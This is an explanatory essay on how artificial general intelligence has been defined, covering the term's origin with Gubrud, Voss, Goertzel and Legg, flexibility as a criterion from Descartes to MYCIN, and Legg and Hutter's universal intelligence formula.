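# Definitions of artificial general intelligence: flexibility, resourcefulness and the tests proposed in their place

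## How the term arose and what its first users meant by it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence that works across tasks and domains rather than in just one. Almost everyone who uses the term accepts that much, but they dispute what else it requires. Researchers now disagree over whether AGI has already arrived, often while looking at the same systems. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has kept an online introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence*, since 2007. In its current version, Wang treats every announcement of AGI's arrival as a personal opinion because the field has never agreed on a definition. Some psychologists doubt that a definition would help. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Alison Gopnik of Berkeley denies that general intelligence exists, in machines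 or in nature.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered one of the shorter definitions in 2022. Elon Musk had just predicted AGI by 2029, and Marcus proposed a bet against it in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. For the bet, he defined AGI as shorthand for any intelligence “flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence”. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind and one of the people behind the term, said he was happy with that definition.

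Marcus's sentence consists of cognitive criteria, which are conditions on what a system's intelligence is like, whatever its owners use it for. An operational definition instead counts a system as AGI when it reaches a specified observable result or measurement. Marcus needed both kinds because no referee could settle a bet on the word "flexible". The letter therefore also lists five tasks, including competent cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, and Marcus would lose if a single system managed three. The later definitions based on jobs automated or profits earned are also operational.

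An operational definition is easier to check than a cognitive one, but a system may meet it in a way that has little to do with the quality people had in mind. Marcus, in *No Virginia, AGI is not imminent* (2023), makes this complaint about benchmarks, the fixed sets of scored tasks on which developers compare systems. A cognitive definition names the quality itself but leaves open how anyone would recognise it. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) raises that objection to definitions based on inner process, such as a requirement that the machine be conscious, because scientists have no agreed method for testing machine consciousness. Flexibility is easier to detect because it shows in behaviour, though only when somebody puts the system into a situation for which nobody prepared it.

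In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), Marcus argues that the people who introduced the term meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, and that recent announcements of AGI depend on changing that meaning. Readers can check the first claim against what those people wrote.

### Narrow AI, strong AI and the g factor

The word "general" distinguishes artificial general intelligence from narrow AI, which is built or trained for one task or domain. Goertzel and Pennachin popularized the term with their book *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). They give playing chess, diagnosing diseases and driving cars as examples of narrow AI, and add that most AI work at the time was narrow.

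Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was the standard example of a specialised system. Peter Voss, an engineer and entrepreneur who contributed a chapter to the book, said on Intel's InTechnology podcast in 2024 that the ingenuity in Deep Blue belonged to its engineers, and that the program could not have played a game of checkers. Voss also recognised the advantages of specialisation. In *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), he remarks that Deep Blue would not have become champion if its designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and make medical diagnoses. Most people in the AGI field think that combining narrow systems does not produce a general one. Wang and Goertzel, in *What Is the Matter Here?* (2012), report a common belief in the field that general systems need a different design from the start.

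The philosopher John Searle introduced the older term “strong AI” in 1980 for the thesis that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind, a thesis he went on to attack. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, later used the same phrase for something close to what people now call AGI, and made “narrow AI” its opposite. A machine could fit one sense without fitting the other. It might do everything a person can do and still, on Searle's view, understand nothing, or it might have a real but feeble mind and be of little use.

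Ben Goertzel, who did the most to spread the newer term "AGI", explained why "strong AI" was unsuitable in an August 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly rude to the builders of existing systems such as Deep Blue, which played strong chess. Philosophers also already had their own meaning for "strong AI".

The other source of the term is psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as picturing a rotated shape. Given many people's scores on many subtests, a statistician can find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between people. Psychologists call this sum g, the general intelligence factor, and IQ tests aim to measure it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, compares g to horsepower, a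 meaningful number that does not explain how a car moves. He considers the idea of "general intelligence" meaningless if it refers to anything more than this statistic.

Voss has confirmed the borrowing, telling Earley Information Science that “general” meant broad and also referred to the psychologists' little g. The connection is loose, because g summarises how people differ from one another and rests on a correlation between their scores on different tests. A chess program can be the best in the world at one test and fail to make sense of the next, so a single high score says much less about a machine's breadth than about a person's. Some in the field still took the analogy literally. In the volume that Wang and Goertzel introduced in 2012, Selmer Bringsjord and John Licato proposed measuring AGI with intelligence tests that psychologists had made for people.

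### The search for a title

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" came from outside AI research. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate between the great powers, and Gubrud feared that two technologies could break it. One was the molecular assembler, a hypothetical machine that builds things from molecules up, including copies of itself. If the number of assemblers doubles with each generation, a country that starts one generation late faces roughly twice as many weapons as it has, so every rival feels pressure to start first.

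The other technology was advanced AI, and AGI was first defined in Gubrud's discussion of it. Gubrud observed that people, more than materials, limit how much a country can produce and how it can fight. They tire, make mistakes and sometimes resist being sent to war. Automation had never removed that limit because nobody had “a general replacement for the human brain”. With such a replacement, factories and armies could run themselves, and the same dangers would follow even if assemblers proved impossible.

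Gubrud used the phrase in his abstract and defined it, which is somewhat more than the use in passing that Goertzel has described. But there is no sign that AI researchers picked it up.

The term that did spread came out of an email discussion a few years later. Goertzel was a mathematician by training who had run an AI company called Webmind in New York. Around 2001 and 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on thinking machines with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel had long used that phrase privately, but he worried that it would offend, because narrow AI is real AI too, and he was doing some of it himself, including work with genomic data. So he asked friends for alternatives.

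Broad AI, wide AI and general AI were among the rejected names, according to the AI Podcast clip *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*. Wang wanted “general artificial intelligence”, which follows the Chinese word order, but the others worried about how Americans would pronounce the acronym. Goertzel wasn't very enthusiastic about the winning name, “artificial general intelligence”, because he thought it lacked the pizazz of a name like “artificial life”.

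Accounts differ on who proposed the term. Goertzel credited Legg, who had once worked for him, in the 2011 blog post and again in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On the podcast he was less sure, saying that it was Legg or Voss and that perhaps each believes he invented it. Voss remembers deciding on the term jointly with Legg and Goertzel. He dated the decision to 2002 on Intel's podcast, but The Atlas Society's short biography, *Peter Voss*, gives 2001.

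One dated document helps establish when the term arose, but not who coined it. On 22 August 2002, Kurzweil's website published Voss's chapter with "AGI" in its heading. The accompanying summary gives the title of the forthcoming book as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. By that summer, at least one contributor was using the phrase and the editors had put it in the subtitle.

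Accounts of the book's date also differ. Goertzel has given it as 2005 more than once, Voss thinks it was 2005, and Wang gives 2006, but Springer's copyright notice is dated 2007. The editors write in the preface that the book had been three years in the making. Counting from 2002, that gives 2005, so they may be remembering when they finished the manuscript. If so, the definition in the preface is a year or two older than the copyright date.

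Goertzel and Pennachin also wrote there that this body of work had never had a name and that they were giving it one. They had evidently not heard of Gubrud, who introduced himself to Goertzel some years later at the second AGI conference. The blog post dates the meeting to 2010, but the MIRI interview gives 2009, which fits better with an annual series that began in 2008. Goertzel has since joked that he is waiting for a Russian to turn up with a use from 1953.

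Little would hang on any of this if the early users had meant the same thing. They did not.

### Three definitions

Under Gubrud's definition, the systems must “rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed”, be able to “acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge”, and be “usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations” that would otherwise require human intelligence.

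*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* classes Gubrud's definition as an analogy to the human brain, which fits the first part of it. But Gubrud adds at once that such systems need not copy the brain's design, be conscious or have any other ability that their work does not demand. What matters is that they can take a person's place in jobs such as running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data or planning a battle. So the first definition of AGI on record already contained an operational test, which was whether the machine could do the work. Companies that later defined AGI by the human labour it could replace had a precedent, whether or not they knew of it.

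Gubrud defined only "advanced" artificial general intelligence, which leaves room for a less advanced kind that falls short of a human brain. He wrote nothing about that kind. He also did not expect machines to stop at human level. A computer that reasons as well as a person, never needs a break, and can be copied without twenty years of schooling for each copy would already be worth more than the person.

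Voss defined general intelligence as the “essential, domain-independent skills” a system needs for “acquiring a wide range of domain-specific knowledge”, or, more briefly, as “the ability to learn anything”, with the qualification “in principle”. Voss considered what the system knows at a given moment secondary, and thought that projects to load machines with huge databases of facts were largely wasted effort.

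The learning must be autonomous, goal-directed and adaptive. Autonomous means that the system learns from whatever data it meets and from its own experiments, without a teacher at every step. Goal-directed means that it learns in pursuit of goals, including new ones, so it must be selective, because the world contains far more detail than any learner can use. Adaptive means that new knowledge builds on old and adjusts when goals or surroundings change. On this account, an AGI is a system that acquires an extremely wide range of knowledge and skills in this way and improves its own cognitive ability as it does so, at first by accumulating knowledge and later by understanding its own design well enough to change it.

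Voss did not make human-level ability a requirement for general intelligence. He placed generality on a continuum that runs from genetically hard-coded responses, through animals such as dogs, which learn a good deal, to self-aware human learning. His own prototype aimed at roughly animal-level cognition and left language, abstract thought and formal logic for later. By this standard, a machine without language could have general intelligence. Few people who use the term today would accept that, and Voss's own wording has changed. On Intel's podcast 22 years later, his description of AGI still emphasised learning but no longer included animals. He called it the ability to learn pretty much any skill that humans can, and more, and gave the work of a scientist, a doctor and a call centre operator as examples.

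Voss gave no argument for a claim as broad as “anything”. He acknowledged that the idea of general intelligence was controversial and took the existence of such abilities as given. In 2007, Wang and Goertzel used more careful wording, which Wang still quotes. They meant only that, with the right experience, an AGI has “the potential to solve any problem in any domain”, not that it can solve every kind of problem. This still ties generality to what a system could learn to do, which no examiner can observe directly. A test can sample a few unfamiliar domains, but someone must then judge how far the result applies to the rest.

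Goertzel and Pennachin defined artificial general intelligence, “loosely speaking”, as AI systems with “a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control”. The systems must also be able to “solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts” and “learn to solve new problems that they didn’t know about” when they were created.

The first of these conditions is unusual. Gubrud did not require self-understanding, Voss expected it mainly at a later stage, and Marcus's sentence does not mention it. The other two are close to Voss's, but Voss valued the ability to acquire skills and gave little credit for already having them, while Goertzel and Pennachin wanted a system that can already solve a variety of problems and can also learn to solve more. The editors put no number on any of these quantities. They acknowledged that general intelligence was not fully well-defined,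 and said that how to define it was one of the questions their contributors were there to discuss.

While Goertzel and Pennachin were editing their book, small workshops with titles about “Human-Level Intelligence” had begun to appear at academic AI conferences. They welcomed the workshops but rejected the phrase. The systems in their book did not necessarily imitate the human brain, and human competence varies so much from task to task that they saw no sensible way to apply a “human level” to a machine built differently. Their preface offers no other standard, so a reader cannot tell how much variety is enough.

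The table compares the three definitions on five points.

| | Gubrud, 1997 | Voss, 2002 | Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence | Anything, in principle, through learning | A variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts |
| Learning of new things | Acquires general knowledge; no mention of new kinds of task | The core of the definition | Learns to solve problems unknown to it at its creation |
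| Comparison with humans | Rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed | No threshold; a continuum from animals to humans | None; the editors reject “Human-Level Intelligence” as the name of the goal |
| Reliability | Not a condition; tirelessness is an advantage | Not a condition; less brittleness is an expected benefit | Absent |
| Use in work or war | A condition | Not a condition; commercial uses are a benefit | Absent |

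The row on reliability is a problem for Marcus, who made reliability one of four criteria, because none of these authors did. Voss came nearest. He expected a learning system to be less brittle, that is, less prone to fail abruptly just outside the conditions its makers had in mind, but he listed this among the technology's advantages and not in the definition. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2012 that general intelligence solves problems in various environments, though “not necessarily being absolutely correct or optimal”. They therefore did not require perfection. Their description is compatible with requiring a machine to be as dependable as a person, but they did not ask for that.

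Marcus's account of the original meaning therefore fits Voss's definition well. It fits Goertzel and Pennachin's on breadth and new problems, but it fits Gubrud's badly, because Gubrud made usefulness in industry and war a condition. Marcus can answer this last point, because the letter to Musk credits Legg with coining the term “in its current usage”. That usage does come from the book, not from Gubrud's arms-control paper, which the book's editors had apparently never seen. The word “robust” is harder to defend, because it has no counterpart in any of the three definitions. The circle around the book also left the question open, and Wang and Goertzel described the precise definition of AGI as part of the field's subject matter, on which theoretical approaches could differ.

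### A community under a new name

People in this circle believed they were defending the original goal of AI's founders in the 1950s, to build thinking machines, against the AI profession. Early attempts such as the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and later Japan's Fifth Generation computer project fell well short. According to Wang and Goertzel, most researchers then grew wary of grand aims and turned to specific problems and single mental functions. Many see this change as a sign that the field matured, with theorems, hard experimental evidence and real applications replacing intuition and toy examples. Wang and Goertzel did not dismiss those achievements, but they saw no clear progress in them towards a general-purpose system. Wang writes that many AGI researchers consider AGI to be the original AI, with the G added because "AI" had come to mean work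 on specific problems.

Goertzel chose a doctorate in mathematics over one in AI partly because the computer science departments of the 1980s preferred narrow systems. He told MIRI that until about 2002, any attempt to build a community around “real AI” seemed hopeless to him. When he did begin, one of his main aims was to find money and collaborators for his own projects.

In 2005 Goertzel started working with Bruce Klein, a futurist whose chief interest was human immortality. Goertzel persuaded him that AGI could solve the biology of life extension. Klein tried to raise money from investors, failed, and decided that the subject needed a higher profile first. The two organised a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. They charged no admission and covered the costs themselves, with Klein paying the larger share. About forty researchers attended, by Wang's count. Goertzel says he fully realised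 there how many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and even projects, that they kept quiet about for fear of their reputations. The first full conference followed in 2008 at the University of Memphis, and a journal in 2009.

Goertzel kept the conferences neutral about method so that logicians, builders of cognitive architectures and neuroscientists could all attend. He thought earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to a particular approach, and he wanted to separate the two. A strict definition would probably have kept some of these researchers away. In 2012, Wang and Goertzel still found no consensus on the objective or methodology of AGI research. They thought the field was more or less held together by the attitude that AI is one problem and that researchers can work on it directly now.

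Embarrassment about the term took longer to fade. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder at DeepMind, gave a talk in San Francisco about approaches to building AGI. According to a profile on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' website, he paused mid-sentence before saying the term. The writer thought he was struck by hearing his own ambition aloud, but he may just have been nervous.

Goertzel never came to think the name was accurate. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* (2017), Goertzel and Monroe call AGI a valuable concept “sociologically” because it emphasises systems that can generalise, but they criticise all three words. They argue that hybrids of biology and machinery will blur what counts as artificial. They also argue that no real mind is wholly general, since people are much smarter in three-dimensional space than they would be in seventeen dimensions.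 Finally, they object that “intelligence” emphasises solving problems and achieving goals, which is only part of what is interesting about humans, dolphins and crows.

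## Flexibility: coping with what one was not prepared for

The first adjective in Marcus's definition, "flexible", is also the oldest of his criteria. Flexibility is the ability to change one's behaviour to suit new tasks, goals or conditions, and most of the difficulty lies in the word "new". A thermostat changes its behaviour when a room cools, but its maker anticipated this and built in the response. Those who made flexibility a test of intelligence wanted to know what a creature or machine does in situations for which it has no built-in response.

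### Reason as a universal instrument

In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes thought that nobody could tell a machine with the organs and outward form of an ape from a real ape, but that two tests would expose a machine in human form. First, although it might utter words, and even cry out when touched in a particular place, it could not rearrange its words to answer whatever people said to it. Second, however well it did some tasks, it would fail at others, showing that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and without knowledge.

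Descartes called reason “an universal instrument” that can be used on every occasion, whereas a bodily organ needs “a particular arrangement for each particular action”. A machine that coped with everything would therefore need a separate arrangement for every situation in life. He thought it “morally impossible”, meaning impossible in practice, for any machine to contain so many.

He judged animals by the same rule. Many of them do some things better than people and show no skill at all in others. He argued that if their successes came from reason, they would have more reason than people and would do everything better. He concluded that animals have no reason, and compared them to a clock, which consists only of wheels and weights but measures time more exactly than a person can. The comparison supports the modest conclusion that excellence at one task is no evidence of general ability,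 which applies equally to Deep Blue. It doesn't show that animals lack reason altogether, because reason might come in degrees.

Early psychologists assumed that it did, since they had set out to measure it. William Stern published the IQ formula, for which he is best known, in a 1912 book translated into English as *The Psychological Methods of Testing Intelligence*. He defined intelligence there as an individual's general capacity “consciously to adjust his thinking” to new requirements, or “general mental adaptability to new problems and conditions of life”. He called talent a “material efficiency” and intelligence a “formal” one. An early reviewer made sense of this by recalling Plato's distinction between matter and form. On that reading, a talent works on particular material, such as music, while intelligence is a way of handling any material.

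Other psychologists wanted to amend the wording. Colvin, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, a 1921 symposium, thought Stern had put too much weight on solving problems. But he found adaptation to one's surroundings too broad a definition, because it would include the instincts of ants and bees. He settled on the capacity to learn, which counts an animal that learns only by trial and error as having some intelligence. Rudolf Pintner, in the same symposium, defined intelligence as adapting adequately to “relatively new situations in life”, which he said requires ease in breaking old habits as well as in forming new ones. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy definitions, including Herbert Woodrow's, “the capacity to acquire capacity”.

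Computer scientists adopted the criterion but were more optimistic about machines. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) proposed that a machine for storing and manipulating symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for “general intelligent action”, by which they meant intelligence of the same scope as people show. In “any real situation”, such a machine can produce behaviour that suits its own ends and is “adaptive to the demands of the environment”, though only “within some limits of speed and complexity”.

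The phrase “any real situation” has much the same scope as Descartes's reference to every occasion. Newell and Simon could disagree with him about machines because the mathematician Alan Turing had described a universal machine in the 1930s. Such a machine can do whatever any other computing machine can do once it has the right program. A single arrangement of parts can therefore perform any number of actions, and Descartes's premise fails. His problem remains in another form, because somebody or something must still supply the right program for an occasion that no programmer expected.

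Newell and Simon also explained why so much software works without flexibility. If a task is narrow, “the full variations in the environment can be accurately foreseen”, and the programmer can deal with them beforehand. The need for intelligence becomes more obvious when people want computers to act as their agents and handle the contingencies of the natural world on their own.

### How expert systems broke

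Expert systems cope poorly with situations their programmers did not foresee. An expert system is a program that holds a specialist's knowledge, often as a long list of rules. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, described such programs as often very impressive within their domains. But he also called them "brittle", meaning that they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually give no warning when they reach their limits.

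His main example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. The physician answered its questions about the patient, the symptoms and the laboratory results by typing single words or stock phrases. When the pattern in one of its rules matched the facts in the database, the program carried out that rule's action, and a series of such steps ended in a recommended course of antibiotics. Within its intended use, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial diseases who worked under the same conditions.

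If a user told MYCIN that the patient had the cholera bacterium in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up, because the diarrhoea needs separate treatment. MYCIN could not take this into account. It had variables for such things as bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but none for illness or death. It also had none for patients, so it never compared one patient's infection with another's. McCarthy thought this would make it difficult to modify MYCIN to learn from experience.

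MYCIN's failures were easier to notice with new bacteria. Researchers came to understand the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN's builders had finished, and when a user entered a bacterium that was not in the program, it returned "unrecognized response". This message at least warned the physician, whereas the cholera recommendation looked like any of the program's good ones.

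McCarthy did not report that anyone was harmed. MYCIN never went into production use, and he presumed that a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea, in which case all the flexibility would come from the physician.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, thought that computers needed more knowledge to cope with the unexpected. They argued that people fall back on more general knowledge when their specialist knowledge fails, though reluctantly, because general knowledge is less powerful. Some of it is common sense, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once. Some comes by analogy from unrelated subjects. A doctor who doesn't know what to do next might picture the disease as an enemy in war, and so think of containing the infection. Their project, Cyc, set out to give a computer a very large store of general knowledge and methods for drawing such analogies.

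Voss doubted in 2002 that a very large database of facts would give a computer much general intelligence, because it lacked “the mechanisms for autonomous knowledge acquisition”. This was a little unfair to the 1985 plan, which did include ways of using analogy to suggest new knowledge. But Lenat and colleagues expected flexibility to come mainly from how much a system knows, while Voss expected it to come from how the system learns.

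### Scope, permanence and price

Voss's general definition, the ability to learn anything, leaves flexibility mostly unexplained, but his paper also gives a more detailed account. It first separates complexity from adaptivity. Complexity runs from thermostats and molluscs up to autonomous flight control and human beings. Adaptivity is “the ability to deal with changing and novel requirements”, and it runs from rigid systems that serve one domain to flexible, general-purpose ones. A system can rank high on one scale and low on the other, as flight control software does if it can only fly.

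Voss then describes flexibility by its scope (how much a system's behaviour can change) and its permanence (how often it changes). His example of narrow scope and great permanence is imprinting, in which a newly hatched gosling learns to follow the first suitable moving thing it sees, usually its mother, and then keeps following it. Innovative, abstract problem solving is at the opposite extreme, because it can concern almost anything and a person can revise the result the next minute.

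Voss names only these two extremes, but his terms also allow for mixed cases. A bee that moves to another patch of flowers when the nectar runs out changes often within a small scope. A machine that could learn any trade, but only once, would have a huge scope and total permanence, so it would be of little use after the trade changed. Pintner had this kind of failure in mind when he made breaking old habits part of intelligence. Permanence can also be too low, since a system that overwrote its skills with every new experience would never build any up. Voss guards against this elsewhere in the paper by requiring that learning be cumulative.

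Flexibility also reduces efficiency. Voss qualified his remark that a more versatile Deep Blue would not have become champion with the words “all other things being equal”. When hardware and engineering time are fixed, any used for language are unavailable for chess. A specialist will therefore tend to beat a generalist with the same resources in the specialist's own domain, and such a defeat is weak evidence against the generalist's intelligence. A generalist with far more resources could still win. But Voss also expected generality to save engineering work, because engineers would solve the general problem once instead of starting afresh in each domain.

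Voss valued acquiring skills over possessing them, which explains the modest tests he chose for his prototype. In one, the system learns spoken commands for moving an artificial eye around simulated rooms, and words for the objects there. In another, it has to discover which objects in a virtual maze help it and which hinder it. Voss acknowledged that other programs had done all this many times, but he thought it significant to do it “without any task-specific programming or parameterization”. A spectator could not see that difference in a single run, because a program written for the maze and one that had learned it might take the same path. The spectator would have to change the maze to tell them apart.

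Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson made a stronger demand in a later paper, *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?* They listed flexibility, along with adaptivity, creativity and robustness, among the features of human intelligence that mainstream AI had not successfully addressed. They blamed the field's habit of solving each kind of problem with a fixed algorithm. A person may handle the same problem differently from one day to the next, because the situation has changed or because of something that happened in between. Wang and his colleagues wanted machines to build their solutions from small steps as they work, choosing each step to fit the circumstances.

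This is probably too strict a condition for flexibility. A program can update its memory by one fixed procedure and still behave differently after every experience. The remaining dispute is mostly about what the word "algorithm" means. Wang and colleagues considered widening it to cover such cases, but replied that each algorithm would then apply to only one occasion.

### Breadth, transfer and learning speed

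In people, flexibility usually comes along with several other abilities, which makes it easy to confuse with them.

Breadth, or generality, is the range of tasks and environments that a system can handle. An examiner can measure it, at least roughly, at a given moment. Flexibility is the ability to cope with tasks the system was not prepared for. A traveller's phrase book has breadth, since it covers restaurants, railway stations and pharmacies, but it is no help with a landlord who wants to renegotiate the rent.

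Transfer means using in one domain what was learned in another. A doctor who borrows an idea from warfare adapts by transfer, but an animal can adapt without it, by trial and error from scratch. Transfer can even hinder adaptation. A British driver who has just arrived in France transfers the habit of keeping left, and needs flexibility to drop it.

Learning speed is how much time or experience a new skill takes. Colvin thought that speed and efficiency of learning were far from perfectly correlated, and he wanted tests that would be fair to someone who thinks “carefully, accurately, but sometimes ponderously”. A slow learner who can eventually master almost anything is more flexible than a quick one who can learn only a few skills. Speed still matters up to a point, because an adjustment that comes after the emergency has passed is useless. Newell and Simon allow for this with their “limits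 of speed”. The AI researcher François Chollet has since based a definition of intelligence on the efficiency of learning.

### Three test cases

A system could consist of a thousand programs, each excellent at one task, and a switchboard that passes each request to the right program. It would be the machine that Descartes thought impossible, or a large part of it, with a separate arrangement for each action. It would have more expert skills than any living person. When none of the programs covers a request, the switchboard can reject it, much as MYCIN did with new bacteria, or pass it to the nearest program, which may produce something like the cholera recommendation. The system can't write the missing program itself. Engineers have to write it, and they also have to rewrite the old programs when the facts change.

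Voss made a similar point about learning systems whose builders carefully select and format the data. He wrote that the extra intelligence “resides in the human, not the software”. The same applies to the bundle, which has breadth without flexibility and lacks general intelligence by both Stern's and Voss's definitions. A company that automated jobs one at a time could end up with such a bundle, so the case also matters for definitions that identify AGI by the work it replaces.

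Not everyone would accept that something is missing. Voss said, in what he called a caricature, that 80% of AI researchers did not believe in general intelligence but in a large collection of specific skills and knowledge. Their view is plausible as an account of how a mind is built. Newell and Simon also denied that there is any single "intelligence principle", and a human mind may well consist of specialised parts.

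Whether the bundle is flexible depends on how its parts work together, and it fails only while the switchboard is a simple directory. If the switchboard could chain programs, a translation program could pass its output to a tax program. A thousand programs make 999,000 ordered pairs and nearly a billion ordered triples, most of them useless. A switchboard that picked out the useful chain for a request unlike any before would be adapting to something new, and the whole system would be flexible to that extent.

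A system that knows a great deal but cannot learn after training is harder to judge. Voss complained in 2002 that many AI systems did all their learning in one batch and often could not adapt beyond their training data without retraining. If such a system only retrieves stored answers, it copes with new situations no better than the bundle does. But its training may also have given it general methods, such as reasoning by analogy or following unfamiliar instructions, that let it work out a response to something new without any lasting change. Similarly, a person whose brain injury prevents new long-term memories may still reason through an unfamiliar puzzle.

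In Voss's terms, a system like this may have a wide scope within one episode and complete permanence from one episode to the next. It can meet Stern's definition, which calls only for adjustment to new requirements, but it fails Colvin's and Voss's, which require learning. The practical disadvantage grows with time, because the system's training data goes out of date and it can never get better at a job by doing it. It seems fair to credit the system with some general intelligence for how it handles new problems. The amount of knowledge it stores is not a reason to do so, since a system that only retrieved answers could store just as much.

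An animal that learns quickly within a small range has the opposite strengths. A rat that eats an unfamiliar food and then falls ill will often avoid the taste after that single experience, but it is much worse at connecting the illness with a light or a sound. The rat adapts its behaviour to a food that may have been new to both it and its ancestors, which a clock cannot do, so Descartes would have been wrong to class the two together. By Colvin's definition the rat has some intelligence, and on Voss's continuum it ranks below human beings. But however quickly it learns, its flexibility has so little scope that few people would call it general intelligence, so Marcus had good reason to ask for “general” as well as “flexible”.

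### Is flexibility only breadth?

A sceptic can object that these cases depend on an artificially short list of tasks. Suppose the list also includes learning a game that nobody has played before and doing a job whose rules changed this morning. A system that succeeds at everything on this longer list must be able to adapt, so flexibility is just breadth over a large enough range. Legg and Hutter take roughly this view. They distilled the definitions they had collected into their own, on which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals “in a wide range of environments”. They didn't mention learning and adapting because they considered them implicit, as capacities that enable an agent to succeed across such a range.

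The objection also applies in practice, because anyone who tests for flexibility has to set tasks and ends up with a list of those the system passed, which looks like a measurement of breadth.

If the range includes every environment, the objection is correct, because a system can't succeed in all of them without adapting to some. But actual tests are finite, and builders who know what is on one can prepare a system for each item. The best reply therefore concerns preparation, and Colvin supplied its main idea in 1921. Intelligence tests then asked about vocabulary, general information and arithmetic, all of which children learn. Colvin argued that such tests reveal the ability to learn only if everyone taking them has had the same opportunity to learn the material. Stern, in *The Psychological Methods of Testing Intelligence*, likewise rejected using schoolwork to compare children from different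 school conditions. If two children know the same fifty words, but one had a tutor and the other had hardly any books, their equal scores don't show equal ability.

The same reasoning applies to machines. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks. Engineers build a bundle of specialists, one prepared for each task, and it passes them all. They prepare a second system, a learner, for only 100 of the tasks, and it passes those and 800 of the others. The bundle has greater breadth, by 1,000 tasks to 900. But the learner passed about 89% of the 900 tasks it wasn't prepared for, while the bundle's score gives no evidence about how it would do on unprepared tasks. If the examiner then sets 100 new tasks of similar difficulty, the learner should pass about 89 of them, and the bundle will probably pass few or none. Flexibility is the part of a system's breadth that goes beyond what it was prepared for. Chollet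 and Wang have each tried to define intelligence in a way that takes account of preparation or prior knowledge.

This reply makes flexibility harder to test, because an examiner now needs to know how the builders prepared the system, and outsiders often don't. It also makes flexibility a matter of degree, since no task is wholly new, which is presumably why Pintner wrote “relatively new”. Lenat and colleagues observed that people deal with novelty as best they can using what they already know. Breadth of knowledge may well be one of the main causes of flexibility, but the two are distinct, since the bundle has plenty of breadth and still lacks flexibility.

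For someone who cares only about results, a bundle that covered every known task might be as good as a flexible system on the day the engineers finished it. The difference would appear later, when a task came up that nobody had listed, as happened to MYCIN with Legionnaires' disease.

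## Generality as a quantity: four attempts at an exact definition

The comparison between the specialists' 1,000 tasks and the learner's 900 gave every task the same weight. That works for a finite list, but there are infinitely many possible tasks, and equal weights on all of them can't add up to a finite total. Anyone who wants a single number for a system's generality has to weight some tasks more than others.

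Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, chose the weights by a mathematical rule. They started from seventy-odd informal definitions they had collected, in which they found three common features: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Their own informal definition, which refers to achieving goals “in a wide range of environments”, combines the three, and their formula expresses it in symbols.

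They defended the sentence by going through ten psychologists' definitions, but they had picked those ten because they took a similar view, so the agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. They also responded to some of the other definitions. Lewis Terman had defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, and they replied that abstract thinking would then need a definition. V. A. C. Henmon had included "knowledge possessed", and they asked whether a library would therefore count as intelligent.

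### Universal intelligence, term by term

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward stands in for the goal, so the method works even if the agent doesn't understand language. A trainer teaches a dog a trick the same way, by giving it a treat when it does the right thing.

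One example is a guessing game with two coins. In each round the agent guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. The agent never receives the rules, so it can do well across many such games only by learning.

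The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of an agent π. The sum Σ adds up the agent's weighted expected rewards over every environment μ whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and it is multiplied by a weight of 2 to the power of minus K(μ). K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the weight.

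Because total reward is capped, an agent's score depends on how quickly it learns. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one, and the available reward halves every round. An agent that needed ten rounds to notice this pattern would have less than a thousandth of the total reward left to collect.

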